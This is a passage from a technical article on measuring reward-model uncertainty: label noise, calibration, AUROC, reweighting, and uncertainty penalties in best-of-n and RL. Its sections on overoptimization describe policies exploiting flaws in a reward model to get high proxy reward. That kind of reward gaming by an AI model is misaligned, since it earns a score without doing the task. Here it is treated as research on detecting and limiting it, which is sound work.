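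Reversals happen when a method's scores run higher on one set than on another for reasons unrelated to errors. All 66 reversals disappeared once Movahhedrad and colleagues replaced the scores with ranks within each set. No reversals occurred on distorted images grouped into four families of distortion, where all 15 comparisons with a consistent winner held for every mix.

A pooled AUROC is still the right metric for a developer who will apply one threshold to everything, since it is useful to know that maths pairs are riskier than chat pairs. But in the example, simply labelling the hard pairs would also give an AUROC of 0.77, without any uncertainty estimate. A good report therefore gives the AUROC, error rate and number of errors for each domain and level of difficulty, and compares the pooled AUROC with that of a baseline that uses only the group. The measure of difficulty should not come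 from the reward model under test, because grouping pairs by the model's own confidence would remove the signal the test is meant to measure. The share of correct responses to a prompt is one alternative.

### How benchmarks set the error rate

The people who build a benchmark largely decide its error rate. Xu and colleagues' reward model was wrong on 13 percent of pairs in RewardBench and 32 percent in RM-Bench. RewardBench includes many deliberately contrasting pairs, such as working code and buggy code, while the pairs in RM-Bench differ more subtly.

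Frick and colleagues built the correctness part of Preference Proxy Evaluations by dropping most very easy and very hard prompts and pairing correct responses with incorrect ones, and these choices affected the error rate. Athene-RM-70B, the reward model with the highest average accuracy, was wrong on 21 percent of the maths pairs and 41 percent of the pairs from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. With the same $t$ and $f$, the flag from the 1,000-pair example would have a precision of 34 percent at the maths error rate and 57 percent at the GPQA error rate.

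Error rates in use can be far lower. If a policy answers a prompt correctly 95 percent of the time, only 9.5 percent of random pairs of its responses contain one correct and one incorrect response. A reward model that misjudges 30 percent of those pairs puts an incorrect response above a correct one in about 3 percent of all pairs. (People may still prefer one of two correct responses, so this counts only errors of correctness.)

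### Reweighting to the error rate in use

A tester who knows how the cases seen in use differ from those in the benchmark can often adjust the results without collecting a new test set. The right adjustment depends on why the error rate differs between the two.

Reweighting by correctness gives all wrong predictions one weight and all right predictions another, so that the weighted error rate matches the error rate in use. The table of three error rates uses this method. It suits test sets whose designers fixed the proportions of right and wrong cases. For example, *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models check solutions, using four correct and four incorrect responses per problem where possible.

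Reweighting by category weights each pair by its category's share in use divided by that category's share in the test set. It suits cases where errors are rarer in use than in the test set because easy prompts are more common. In AUROC, each comparison between two pairs then counts in proportion to the product of their weights.

The choice matters a lot. In the pool of easy and hard pairs, the error rate is 25 percent. If 90 percent of pairs in use are easy, it is 9 percent:

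| Adjustment to a 9% error rate | AUROC | Precision of the low-confidence flag |
|---|---|---|
| By correctness | 0.77 | 20% |
| By category | 0.72 | 45% |

Reweighting by category gives the right answer here, because the flag still marks exactly the hard pairs and 45 percent of those are still wrong. Reweighting by correctness would underestimate the flag's precision by more than half.

Large weights also make results noisier. If a category makes up 50 of 1,000 test pairs but half of the pairs seen in actual use, the reweighted average is about as reliable as one from 190 unweighted pairs.

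### When the errors themselves change

Both adjustments assume that the cases within each group stay the same. In the earlier example of an improved reward model, the error rate fell from 30 to 20 percent because the model corrected many of its low-confidence mistakes. Reweighting the original results by correctness would have predicted an AUROC of 0.65 and a precision of 32 percent for the lowest-confidence flag, but the actual figures were 0.50 and 15 percent.

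A tester can look for such a change without labels by checking how often pairs are flagged in use. But this check is weak, because the predicted and actual rates can be close. Reweighting would have predicted flags on 18.6 percent of pairs, and the improved model still gave 20 percent of pairs its lowest confidence.

Better policies also make different mistakes. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that checkers were worse at spotting errors from strong language models than from weak ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect checkers, cites a checker that rejected 68 percent of a weak model's incorrect responses but only 17 percent of a stronger model's. Reweighting the weak model's errors to match a different overall error rate would not have predicted that drop.

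*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows how a change in the mix of failures can move an AUROC even when the model being tested stays equally good. The paper's AUROC measures how well a score separates successes from failures, but the same arithmetic applies to error detection. In one experiment, solutions to school maths problems had to meet a format requirement as well as the rest of the task, and the scorer checked only the format. As the policy learned the format, the scorer's AUROC for overall success fell from 0.92 to 0.51, although its AUROC for separating successes from format failures was still 0.995. The overall AUROC fell because the share of failures with the correct format rose from 16 to 96 percent, and a format scorer can't detect those failures.

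If testers record the type of each failure, they can recover the original comparison by reweighting the types, as long as every type still occurs. In another of Cieślak and Łubiński's experiments, for one language model, training removed the relevant type of failure from every pool of responses they could evaluate, so reweighting could not restore it. The same limit applies to a reward model's errors on responses that a policy learns to write only during reinforcement learning.

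## How mistakes in the labels distort each metric

The calculations so far treated every label as correct. Suppose careless raters randomly reversed 10 percent of the labels in the 1,000-pair example. The reward model's choices and confidences stay the same, but its ECE rises from 0.05 to 0.09, its AUROC falls from 0.65 to 0.61, and its selective risk at 20 percent coverage rises from 14 to 21 percent. A developer with a 15 percent risk target could safely keep the most confident fifth of the pairs, but with these labels no threshold appears to meet the target.

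### Random flips

A pair has only two responses, so reversing its label turns a right choice into an apparent error, and an error into an apparently right choice. If the true accuracy is $a$ and the flip rate is $f$, then

$$\text{observed accuracy} = a(1-f) + (1-a)f = a(1-2f) + f$$

At a confidence of 0.95, the true accuracy of 86 percent becomes 0.86 × 0.8 + 0.1, or 78.8 percent, and the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 9 to 16 points. At a confidence of 0.55, accuracy falls by only one point, because flipping labels changes little when the model is right about half the time. Random flips therefore make a model look overconfident, mostly where it is most accurate. They can also hide underconfidence. If a model is right on 98 percent of the pairs where its confidence is 0.88, its observed accuracy is 88 percent and it looks well calibrated.

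The same formula applies to selective risk, which can't fall below the flip rate however good the model is. Collecting more pairs doesn't help if the flip rate stays the same. A million pairs would still give an ECE of 0.09.

For AUROC, Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove a linear relationship:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{observed}} = (1-\alpha-\beta)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}$$

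In error detection, α is the share of apparent errors that are actually right choices, and β is the share of apparently right choices that are actually errors. In the example, the flips make 70 right choices look like errors and 30 errors look like right choices. That leaves 340 apparent errors and 660 apparently right choices, so α is 70/340, or 0.21, and β is 30/660, or 0.05. The observed AUROC is 0.75 × 0.65 + 0.13, or about 0.61.

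Because the relationship is linear, random flips don't change which of two uncertainty scores looks better on the same choices, apart from sampling noise. They only shrink the difference, here by a quarter. Two reward models with different error rates have different values of α and β, so random flips can change which model's uncertainty score looks better.

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler formula, (1 − 2f) × AUROC + f, but it matches Menon and colleagues' formula only when right and wrong choices are equally common. The difference is small in the example (0.62 instead of 0.61) but large for an accurate model. If only 3 percent of 1,000 choices are wrong, flipping 10 percent of the labels leaves 27 of the 30 real errors labeled as errors and adds 97 false ones. An AUROC of 0.65 then drops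 to 0.53, while the simpler formula still gives 0.62.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found a similar problem in 598 images from ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of hard images. For the five most accurate models, 31 to 37 percent of recorded errors were on images that two AI judges considered mislabelled. A method that perfectly predicted those models' real errors would have missed about a third of the recorded ones.

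### When raters slip on hard pairs

Real raters probably make more mistakes on close pairs than on easy ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studied how people want chatbots to use remembered facts about them, ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response in 68 percent of the 75 repeated comparisons, but in only 59 percent (17 of 29) of those where they had first called it "slightly" better. The rate for the other 46 works out to 74 percent. With so few comparisons, the difference could be due to chance.

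When AI judges disagree about a pair, people tend to disagree about it too. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), four people compared corrections of ungrammatical text. They reached a consensus on 62 percent of the 50 pairs where three language models had agreed, and on 38 percent of the 50 where the models had split.

This pattern can make an uninformative uncertainty score look useful. For example, suppose a reward model is right on 90 percent of pairs at every level of confidence, so its true AUROC is 0.5. The labels are all correct for the more confident half of the pairs, but 30 percent are wrong for the other half, which raters also find hard. The observed accuracy is then 90 percent in the first half and 66 percent in the second, and the AUROC appears to be 0.67. The AUROC is higher because wrong labels, which are counted as model errors, are more common where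 the model is uncertain.

The effect is smaller if the model is already near chance on the pairs it is unsure of. In the 1,000-pair example, suppose the labels are wrong on 30 percent of pairs at a confidence of 0.55, on 20 percent at 0.65 and on none of the others. Again, 10 percent of all labels are wrong, but the AUROC rises only from 0.65 to 0.66. The risk at 20 percent coverage stays at 14 percent, because the labels for the most confident pairs are correct.

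Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) analyse the general case in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. AUROC comes out too high if labelling mistakes favour answers with low uncertainty, and too low if they favour answers with high uncertainty. The distortion differs between uncertainty methods, so it can change their ranking.

They found an example in answer length. They tested eight uncertainty methods on four question-answering datasets and marked the answers in seven ways, some of which compare the wording with a reference answer. Many of these wording comparisons give short answers better marks, and several uncertainty methods give long answers higher uncertainty scores. Using an answer's length as its uncertainty did about as well as actual uncertainty methods under such marking, but came last when another language model judged the answers. The language-model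 judges also agreed best with people, who had checked 450 answers.

Ielanskyi and colleagues show that the choice of how to mark answers can make an uncertainty method look much better. Under their reference labels, a method based on the least likely word fragment in an answer ranked among the top three on an eighth of the datasets. When they chose the way of marking that most favoured this method, it ranked among the top three on half of them.

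Length could cause the same problem for reward models, since both they and their judges may favour long responses. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that the correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 with clean training labels to 0.39 when half the labels were swapped, which made them pure noise.

### When the labels repeat the model's mistakes

Suppose the labels match half of the reward model's wrong choices at every confidence level and are otherwise correct. This could happen if good writing leads both the model and the raters to choose a wrong answer.

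| Confidence | Truly right | Appears right, 10% random flips | Appears right, half of mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 55% | 54.0% | 77.5% |
| 0.65 | 62% | 59.6% | 81.0% |
| 0.75 | 69% | 65.2% | 84.5% |
| 0.85 | 78% | 72.4% | 89.0% |
| 0.95 | 86% | 78.8% | 93.0% |
| All | 70% | 66.0% | 85.0% |

With shared mistakes, the model's accuracy appears to be 85 percent and its ECE is 0.11. Its average confidence is 0.75, so an overconfident model looks underconfident. A developer who used temperature scaling to correct this would raise the model's confidence and make it more overconfident.

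The AUROC falls slightly, to 0.62, because the mistakes in the labels hide the same proportion of confident and unconfident errors. It would rise if they hid mainly confident errors. If the labels repeated all 72 mistakes made at confidences of 0.85 and 0.95 and no others, the AUROC would appear to be 0.79, and the risk at 40 percent coverage would appear to be zero when it is actually 18 percent.

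The tester cannot detect the problem with any statistic computed from these labels alone. A different reward model that really was right on 85 percent of pairs, with the same accuracy at each confidence level, would produce exactly the same data when tested against correct labels. The tester needs information from a source unlikely to make the same mistakes, such as an expert who checks facts or a program that runs the code.

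Other reward models can help identify some of the wrong labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method from educational testing to flag items whose labels look suspicious, based on the pattern of many models' right and wrong answers. Of the flagged items, 81 percent turned out to be mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3 percent of the others. One leading reward model agreed with 78 percent of the detected wrong labels, while its peers agreed with 38 percent. According to the paper, this is consistent with the benchmark having leaked into the model's training data, or with developers having tuned the model to the benchmark. Scoring that model against the original labels would count many of its mistakes as successes. However, the audit is unlikely to find mistakes that nearly all the models share, because those labels would not look suspicious.

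Gleave and Irving's oracle has the same weakness. Its known probabilities avoid random label noise, but it learned from human comparisons, so it would have learned any mistake common among the raters, and that mistake would then count as correct when error is measured.

### Calibrated to raters or to the truth

Labels can conflict without any of them being a mistake. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) allows even "clean" labels to be uncertain and uses "noise" only for the uncertainty that corruption adds. In preference data, clean labels are uncertain because people want different things, while noise comes from people misreading a response or clicking the wrong button.

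If 60 percent of people prefer response A, a reward model that gives A a probability of 0.6 is as good as it can be. When it is tested on many such pairs, each labeled with one random person's vote, it is right about 60 percent of the time and its ECE is about 0. But if each label is the majority's choice, the model is right every time with a confidence of 0.6, so its ECE is 0.40.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, demonstrated this on a dataset in which 100 people judged how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. They built an oracle that predicts the exact share of votes for each option, and tested it against the majority's choice:

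| Predictor | ECE against the majority label | Average distance from the vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| Language model (RoBERTa) | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| The same model after temperature scaling | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Oracle | 0.25 | 0 |

The oracle has the worst ECE even though it predicts the votes perfectly. The dataset exaggerates this effect, since its cases were chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed on them.

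Baan and colleagues propose the measure in the last column. For a pair of responses, it is the difference between the predicted probability that one response is preferred and the share of people who prefer it. The measure evaluates each pair separately, so errors on different pairs can't cancel out. Temperature scaling improved it only a little and left fewer cases with almost perfect predictions. However, the measure needs many votes per pair. With one vote per pair, ECE remains useful as long as the tester keeps the individual votes and interprets the result as calibration to raters.

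*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses an ensemble in which each member represents one consistent point of view. The weighted share of members that prefer response A should equal the share of annotators who do. The paper measures the average squared difference between these shares and proves that estimating the annotators' share from a few votes adds a constant to it. The constant is the average of $p(1-p)/n$, where $p$ is the true share and $n$ is the number of votes per pair. With four votes and a 60–40 split, it is 0.06, about twice the squared error of a model that is off by 0.17.

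The constant is the same for every ensemble, so it doesn't affect comparisons on the same data. A tester can also remove it by subtracting $\hat p(1-\hat p)/(n-1)$ for each pair, where $\hat p$ is the observed share. This requires at least two independent votes per pair.

On four datasets, ensembles of two to four reward models matched the vote shares better than any single reward model did when all of its preference was assigned to its higher-scoring response. That is a weak baseline, because a single reward model can already express a 60–40 split through the sigmoid. The result still matters for uncertainty tests, because disagreement in such an ensemble represents disagreement among people and is therefore aleatoric. A tester who treated it as epistemic would expect errors where people only disagree.

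A reward model can match its raters and still be wrong about which response is better. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer a fluent answer with a false claim to a clumsy correct one. A model that gives the false answer a 0.70 probability of being preferred is perfectly calibrated to raters, but it ranks the wrong answer higher, and collecting more votes won't correct the label. Votes are the right test of whether a model predicts what users will choose, but testing whether it favors correct answers requires checking the answers for correctness.

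### How noisy preference labels are

Most studies measure how often labels agree, not how often they are wrong. If two raters judge the same pairs, each makes mistakes at rate $f$, and their mistakes are independent, then

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - 2f(1-f)$$

so an agreement rate implies an error rate. In *TaP* (2025), a project that generates preference data automatically, people agreed with each other on nearly 80 percent of pairs, while language models agreed with each other on more than 90 percent. The team behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) relabelled pairs using language models guided by people, and compared the results with the original human labels.

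| Comparison | Agreement | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same person three days later, all pairs (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | 68% | 20% |
| Same person three days later, "slightly better" pairs | 59% | 29% |
| Two people (*TaP*) | nearly 80% | about 11% |
| Two language models (*TaP*) | over 90% | below about 5% |
| Relabelled against original, objective pairs (*Skywork-Reward-V2*) | 87% | 7% |
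| Relabelled against original, subjective pairs | 77% | 13% |

The implied error rates are too high if some of the disagreement is a real difference in taste, and too low if the raters share mistakes. Shared mistakes are a serious problem when the raters are language models, which may agree because they have the same blind spots. Repeated judgments by the same person come closest to isolating noise because they exclude differences between people, although one person's taste can also change in three days.

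Halpern and colleagues report that the majority averaged 63 percent of annotators in MultiPref, 74 percent in HelpSteer2 and 84 percent in a dataset of Reddit summaries. If people were evenly divided on every pair, chance alone would still produce an average majority of 75 percent with three votes and 69 percent with four. HelpSteer2 averages 3.5 votes per pair, so its 74 percent is hardly evidence of consensus. MultiPref's figure is even below the chance level for four votes, presumably because of how the researchers counted ties. The summaries, with more than seven votes per pair, show much clearer agreement.

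### Noise in the gold reward

A noisy gold reward adds a random error to every gold-reward gap. If this error is unrelated to the uncertainty score and to the true gap, it weakens the signed correlation:

$$\text{observed correlation} = \text{true correlation} \times \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(g)}{\operatorname{Var}(g)+\operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon)}}$$

where $g$ is the true signed gap and ε is the error in the gold reward. If the two variances are equal, a true correlation of 0.40 appears as 0.28. The formula is exact for Pearson correlation and approximate for rank correlation.

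A tester can correct for the effect by having two people rate each response independently and computing the gap once with each rating. The correlation between the two sets of gaps estimates the fraction under the square root. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of that fraction gives the corrected correlation. This does not work with a gold reward model, which gives a response the same score every time, so its mistakes are systematic and scoring the response twice reveals none of them.

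The correction is only rough for absolute gaps, because taking the absolute value distorts the noise. A gold error can enlarge or shrink a big gap, but can only enlarge a gap of zero. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 1 and 2, a perfect uncertainty score had a correlation of 0.35 with the absolute gap. Gold noise with a standard deviation of 1 reduces this to 0.24, and the formula for signed gaps raises it only to 0.29.

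Label noise can even create a correlation if its size varies between responses. Suppose the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 everywhere, so that no score can predict their size. The gold reward is exact for the half of the responses with low uncertainty, but its errors have a standard deviation of 1.7 for the other half. The measured gaps then have standard deviations of 1 and 2, and the correlation is 0.35, the same as for the perfect score. The expected signed correlation would stay at zero, which is another reason to report both correlations.

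### Corrections and what they assume

The simplest remedy is to collect several labels per pair. If three raters are each independently wrong on 10 percent of pairs, their majority is wrong on only 2.8 percent. But on a pair that 60 percent of people label wrongly, a majority of three is wrong 65 percent of the time, so voting makes mistakes that most people share more likely. A tester can also keep only the pairs on which raters agree or have a clear preference, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* does for its tests. This gives cleaner labels, but the results apply only to easier pairs.

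Ielanskyi and colleagues use several language models as judges, compute the AUROC separately with each judge's labels, and average the results. In their tests, the AUROC from a single judge varied with the choice of judge, with a standard deviation of up to 0.04, and using four judges roughly halved this. Averaging reduces the effect of errors specific to individual judges but leaves any bias they share.

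Three raters also make it possible to estimate each one's error rate without knowing any correct answers. If their mistakes are independent and equally likely on every pair, then for raters $i$ and $j$

$$2 \times \text{agreement}_{ij} - 1 = (1-2f_i)(1-2f_j)$$

Suppose rater 1 agrees with each of the others on 74 percent of pairs, and raters 2 and 3 agree with each other on 68 percent. The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.48 and 0.36. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives $(1-2f_1)^2 = 0.64$, so rater 1 is wrong on 10 percent of pairs. The other two are each wrong on 20 percent.

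In *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, Hanada and Futami (2026) develop this idea for calibration and allow each rater to have different error rates for the two possible answers. One rater is generally not enough, but they prove that two can suffice if the tester also splits the cases into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group with different shares of positive cases.

Once the tester knows the flip rate, correcting the ECE is easy. Each bin's true accuracy is

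$$a = \frac{\text{observed accuracy} - f}{1-2f}$$

which turns the 78.8 percent at a confidence of 0.95 back into 86 percent. The flip rate can differ between bins. As *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out, the tester needs only the average noise in each bin and doesn't have to know which labels are wrong.

Recalibrating to noisy labels without correcting for the noise can make calibration worse. If 10 percent of labels were flipped at random, it would lower the example model's top confidence from 0.95 to 0.79, well below the true accuracy of 0.86. Hanada and Futami saw this effect when they added label noise to data for predicting people's income. The ECE against the original labels was 0.066 before recalibration, 0.092 after ordinary recalibration to the noisy labels, and 0.008 after corrected recalibration with the same method. The correction was less reliable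 with temperature scaling, where it made the ECE worse on one of their four datasets.

They also tried real human labels for photos of animals and vehicles, with three people labeling each photo. Recalibrating to the average answer cut the ECE measured against those answers from 0.028 to 0.005, but raised the ECE measured against the reference labels. Their correction reversed both changes, even though nobody had verified its assumptions for these labels. One assumption, that a rater's error rate doesn't depend on the model's score, fails if the same pairs are hard for both the rater and the model.

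Having careful experts relabel a random subsample requires fewer assumptions. If experts overturn 20 of 200 labels, the estimated flip rate is 10 percent, with a standard error of 2 points. They should recheck some pairs at each level of confidence, to reveal noise that depends on difficulty, and include pairs on which the model appears right. In the example with shared mistakes, all 150 apparent errors are real and another 150 are hidden among the 850 choices that appear right, so experts who rechecked only the apparent errors would find no wrong labels. The tester can also estimate α and β directly from the subsample and then solve Menon and colleagues' formula for the true AUROC, provided that label mistakes don't depend on the uncertainty score among truly right choices or among truly wrong ones.

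If nobody has measured the flip rate, the tester can report a range. The table starts from the metrics observed with 10 percent random flips and shows what the true values would be under different assumptions:

| Assumed flip rate | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Risk at 20% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66% | 0.09 | 0.61 | 21% |
| 5% | 68% | 0.07 | 0.63 | 18% |
| 10% | 70% | 0.05 | 0.65 | 14% |
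| 15% | 73% | 0.02 | 0.68 | 9% |
| 20% | 77% | 0.02 | 0.73 | 2% |

A reward model with these results could be clearly overconfident or almost perfectly calibrated. But if the flip rate is the same everywhere, it can't exceed the lowest error rate in any large group, which is 21 percent here. Menon and colleagues use a similar idea to estimate noise rates from the range of predicted probabilities.

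The range is much wider if wrong labels can fall anywhere. In the example, 28 of the 200 most confident pairs are apparent errors. If up to 5 percent of the 1,000 labels are wrong, as many as 50 wrong labels could be in this group, so the true risk could be anywhere from 0 to 39 percent. A developer who plans to keep only these 200 pairs can resolve this uncertainty by having experts relabel them, which costs a fifth as much as relabelling the whole set.

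## Which metrics bear on the results of optimization

Even with perfect labels, an uncertainty score can do well on a metric and make no difference to the policy. Suppose a reward model gives four responses to a maths problem rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and gives four responses to a chat prompt the same rewards. Its uncertainty is 2 for every maths response and 0.5 for every chat response. If the model does make larger errors on maths, an AUROC or rank correlation pooled across the two prompts will be good. But subtracting the uncertainty lowers the rewards for each prompt's four responses equally, so best-of-n picks the same response as before.

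### What a penalty can change

Best-of-n with a penalty keeps the response with the highest selection score,

$$S = r - \lambda u$$

where $r$ is the reward, $u$ the uncertainty and λ the penalty weight. Adding the same amount to $u$ for every response to a prompt changes no choice. Doubling every $u$ changes nothing either, provided the developer halves λ. If the developer tunes λ on held-out prompts, all that counts is how uncertainty differs between responses to the same prompt.

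The same holds for reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$. If β is the weight of that penalty, the ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{S(x,y)/\beta}$$

Subtracting a constant from every reward for a prompt multiplies all these terms by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1.

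The scale of the uncertainty matters if theory fixes the penalty weight in advance. Hahami and colleagues imagine an adversary who can shift the distribution of a response's reward downwards, at a cost that grows with the size of the shift. If the distribution is normal with mean μ and variance σ², and the adversary's cost has the same weight β, the worst case is μ − σ²/(2β). With β = 0.1, the penalty is five times the variance. A model that reports twice the correct standard deviation then produces four times the correct penalty, which affects the policy.

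The formula can also fail when an ensemble's rewards fall into two clusters. If eight members give a response a reward of 2 and two give it −1, the mean is 1.4 and the variance is 1.44. With β = 0.1, the formula gives −5.8, far below the lowest reward from any member. Hahami and colleagues' exact expression, $-\beta \log \mathbb{E}[e^{-r/\beta}]$, gives −0.84.

### When errors are normal

A simple model shows how much a penalty can gain. Among the responses to one prompt, let the true reward, the reward model's error and the uncertainty each have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The true reward is independent of the other two, and ρ is the correlation between the uncertainty and the signed error. The reward is the true reward plus the error, so the variance of the selection score is 2 + λ² − 2λρ, and its correlation with the true reward is

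$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2 + \lambda^2 - 2\lambda\rho}}$$

This correlation is highest at λ = ρ, where it equals $1/\sqrt{2-\rho^2}$. The expected true reward of the selected response is the correlation times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws (2.51 for n = 100).

| Selection score | Correlation with true reward | Expected true reward, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.71 | 1.77 |
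| Best penalty, ρ = 0.36 | 0.73 | 1.83 |
| Best penalty, ρ = 0.8 | 0.86 | 2.15 |
| True reward itself | 1 | 2.51 |

A correlation of 0.36 improves selection very little. (Gleave and Irving's best ensemble also reached 0.36, but that was a correlation with the size of the error, a different quantity.) The penalty can also easily do harm, because any weight λ above 2ρ makes selection worse than no penalty. With ρ = 0.36, a weight of 1 lowers the score's correlation with true reward to 0.66.

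In this model, if ideal reinforcement learning moves the policy a KL divergence of $D$ from its starting point, the policy's expected true reward rises by the same correlation times $\sqrt{2D}$.

All of this is an illustration. Real uncertainty scores needn't be independent of the true reward, and real errors needn't be normal.

### When uncertainty gives only the size of the error

An uncertainty score can help even if it has no correlation with the signed error. Suppose true rewards have a standard normal distribution, and a response's error is normal with mean zero and a known standard deviation $s$. Given the reward $r$, the expected true reward is

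$$\frac{r}{1+s^2}$$

A response with a reward of 3 and an error spread of 1 is worth 1.5 on average. One with a reward of 2.5 and a spread of 0.5 is worth 2.0, so it is the better choice despite its lower score.

The signed correlation can be zero even when higher uncertainty goes with more overrating among high-scoring responses, the only ones that selection picks. Suppose half the responses have an error spread of 0.5 and the other half have a spread of 2. Among responses with a reward of 3, the model overrates the first group by 0.6 on average and the second by 2.4. Among those with a reward of −3, it underrates them by the same amounts, and the signed correlation over all responses is zero.

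With this mix and n = 100, picking the response with the highest reward almost always selects one with a spread of 2, whose true reward is about 1.0 on average. Picking the response with the highest expected true reward raises that average to about 2.0. A tester who computed only the signed correlation over all responses would have rejected this uncertainty score.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* makes a similar point about risk with a three-option example. The researchers drew noisy reward estimates around known true rewards 1,000 times and optimized a policy on each draw. The policy ended up worse than its starting point in 39 percent of draws when the optimization used only the estimates, and in 0.15 percent when it also used the known variances.

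Their method for language models multiplies the penalty for leaving the starting policy by the variance of each response's reward. They trained 80 policies this way and 80 with plain PPO for each combination of language model and reward source, and true reward varied less among the variance-aware policies. But this may only be because those policies stayed closer to the starting policy. In some experiments, a language model supplied a range of plausible scores in place of an ensemble. A range 20 points wide has a variance of 33, which makes the penalty 33 times as strong as in plain PPO. A fairer comparison would match how far the two kinds of policy moved from the starting policy.

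### When a few errors are very large

Both calculations change if errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are much more common than a normal distribution allows. Return to the model with unit spreads, but suppose one response in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model. It gets a reward of 10, although its true reward is 0, the average. The table gives the expected true reward of the selected response:

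| n | No penalty | Uncertainty with ρ = 0.8 on ordinary responses that misses the flaw | Uncertainty that flags only the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.08 | 1.31 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 1.60 | 1.95 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 1.02 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.72 |

Without a penalty, the true reward rises and then falls to zero as optimization continues, which is overoptimization. The problem is barely visible in the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward, which the proxy's flaw lowers only from 0.71 to 0.69.

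For large n, rank correlation ranks the two uncertainty scores in the wrong order. The score that misses the flaw has a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the signed gap, while the score that catches it has one of only about 0.05, because it gives no information about 999 in 1,000 responses. The formula for the expected true reward also fails. With $s$ = 1, it estimates a true reward of 5 for a response with a reward of 10, when the true reward is 0.

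Testers should therefore measure overrating among the responses that best-of-n sampling would select at the n they intend to use. For heavy-tailed rewards, Hahami and colleagues suggest basing penalties on low quantiles of the predicted reward instead of its variance. These penalties help only if the predicted distribution includes the possibility that the response is bad.

### Benchmark metrics and trained policies

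Few studies have compared benchmark metrics with the policies that result from training. Frick and colleagues did so for nine reward models, using Preference Proxy Evaluations:

1. They drew 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 8,000 prompts.
2. Each reward model picked its highest-scoring response as "chosen" and one at a random rank as "rejected".
3. They trained a copy of Llama on each of the nine datasets with DPO, a method that learns directly from pairs without reinforcement learning.
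4. They put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena with three unmodified Llama models for six days in September 2024, and collected 12,190 votes.

The resulting policies had Arena scores from 1172 to 1216, so the best would be expected to win about 56 percent of votes against the worst. The untrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 1178. Four of the nine reward models produced policies that scored slightly below this starting model, though within the margin of error.

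Accuracy on human votes predicted these scores best. Two of the confidence metrics, separability and confidence agreement, correlated somewhat with the scores, but no more strongly than accuracy did. A reward model's ability to rank 20 existing chatbots had almost no correlation with the scores. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their evaluation overall. It rose to 0.80 when they judged each reward model by its accuracy in its weakest categories, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category.

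With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also compared dozens of combinations of metric and category, so some would show high correlations by chance. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the outcome, but the nine models were chosen partly for doing well on RewardBench, so their scores vary little and any real relationship is hard to detect.

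The result provides little evidence for or against uncertainty scores, since these confidence metrics only concern rankings of chatbots and the training didn't use uncertainty. It does support the modest claim that an accurate reward model is more useful than one that is merely steady in its rankings. DPO on 16 samples per prompt is also mild optimization, and Frick and colleagues suggest that metrics of overoptimization may matter more for methods that optimize more strongly.

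*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) questions whether accuracy is enough, because benchmarks mostly contain pairs with one better response and so don't penalize a reward model for scoring equally good responses differently. When the prompt asked for a winner at Wimbledon 2019, one popular reward model gave the men's singles champion −1.3 and a men's doubles champion −19.3, though both are correct answers. A player who hadn't won anything got −18.8, higher than the doubles champion. A policy trained on such rewards learns the reward model's arbitrary preferences along with the real ones.

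Their remedy groups responses whose rewards are too close to tell apart and gives every response in a group the same reward, rather than penalising uncertainty. To form the groups, they score each response repeatedly with random parts of the reward model switched off, and use the variance in the scores. In tests on instruction following and two sets of maths problems, policies trained on the grouped rewards were never significantly worse than those trained on the raw ones, and often much better.

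The scale of the uncertainty matters here too, because an estimate twice too large would make the method tie good responses with bad ones. The test should measure how often the method ties equally good responses and how often it still separates unequal ones. Error-detection AUROC can't measure this because it requires a right answer for every pair, and equally good responses don't have one.

### Averaging and penalizing in ensembles

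In the best-known test of ensemble penalties, Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data, changing only the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters to label the data and evaluate the results. They compared three ways to combine the rewards: the mean, the lowest value, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

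For best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses, all three rules beat the average single reward model, raising final gold reward by up to about 30 percent with clean training labels and about 75 percent when 25 percent of the labels were wrong. None of the three overoptimized with clean labels, and only the mean did with wrong labels. Most of the benefit thus came from averaging, and using the disagreement between members helped further mainly when the labels were noisy.

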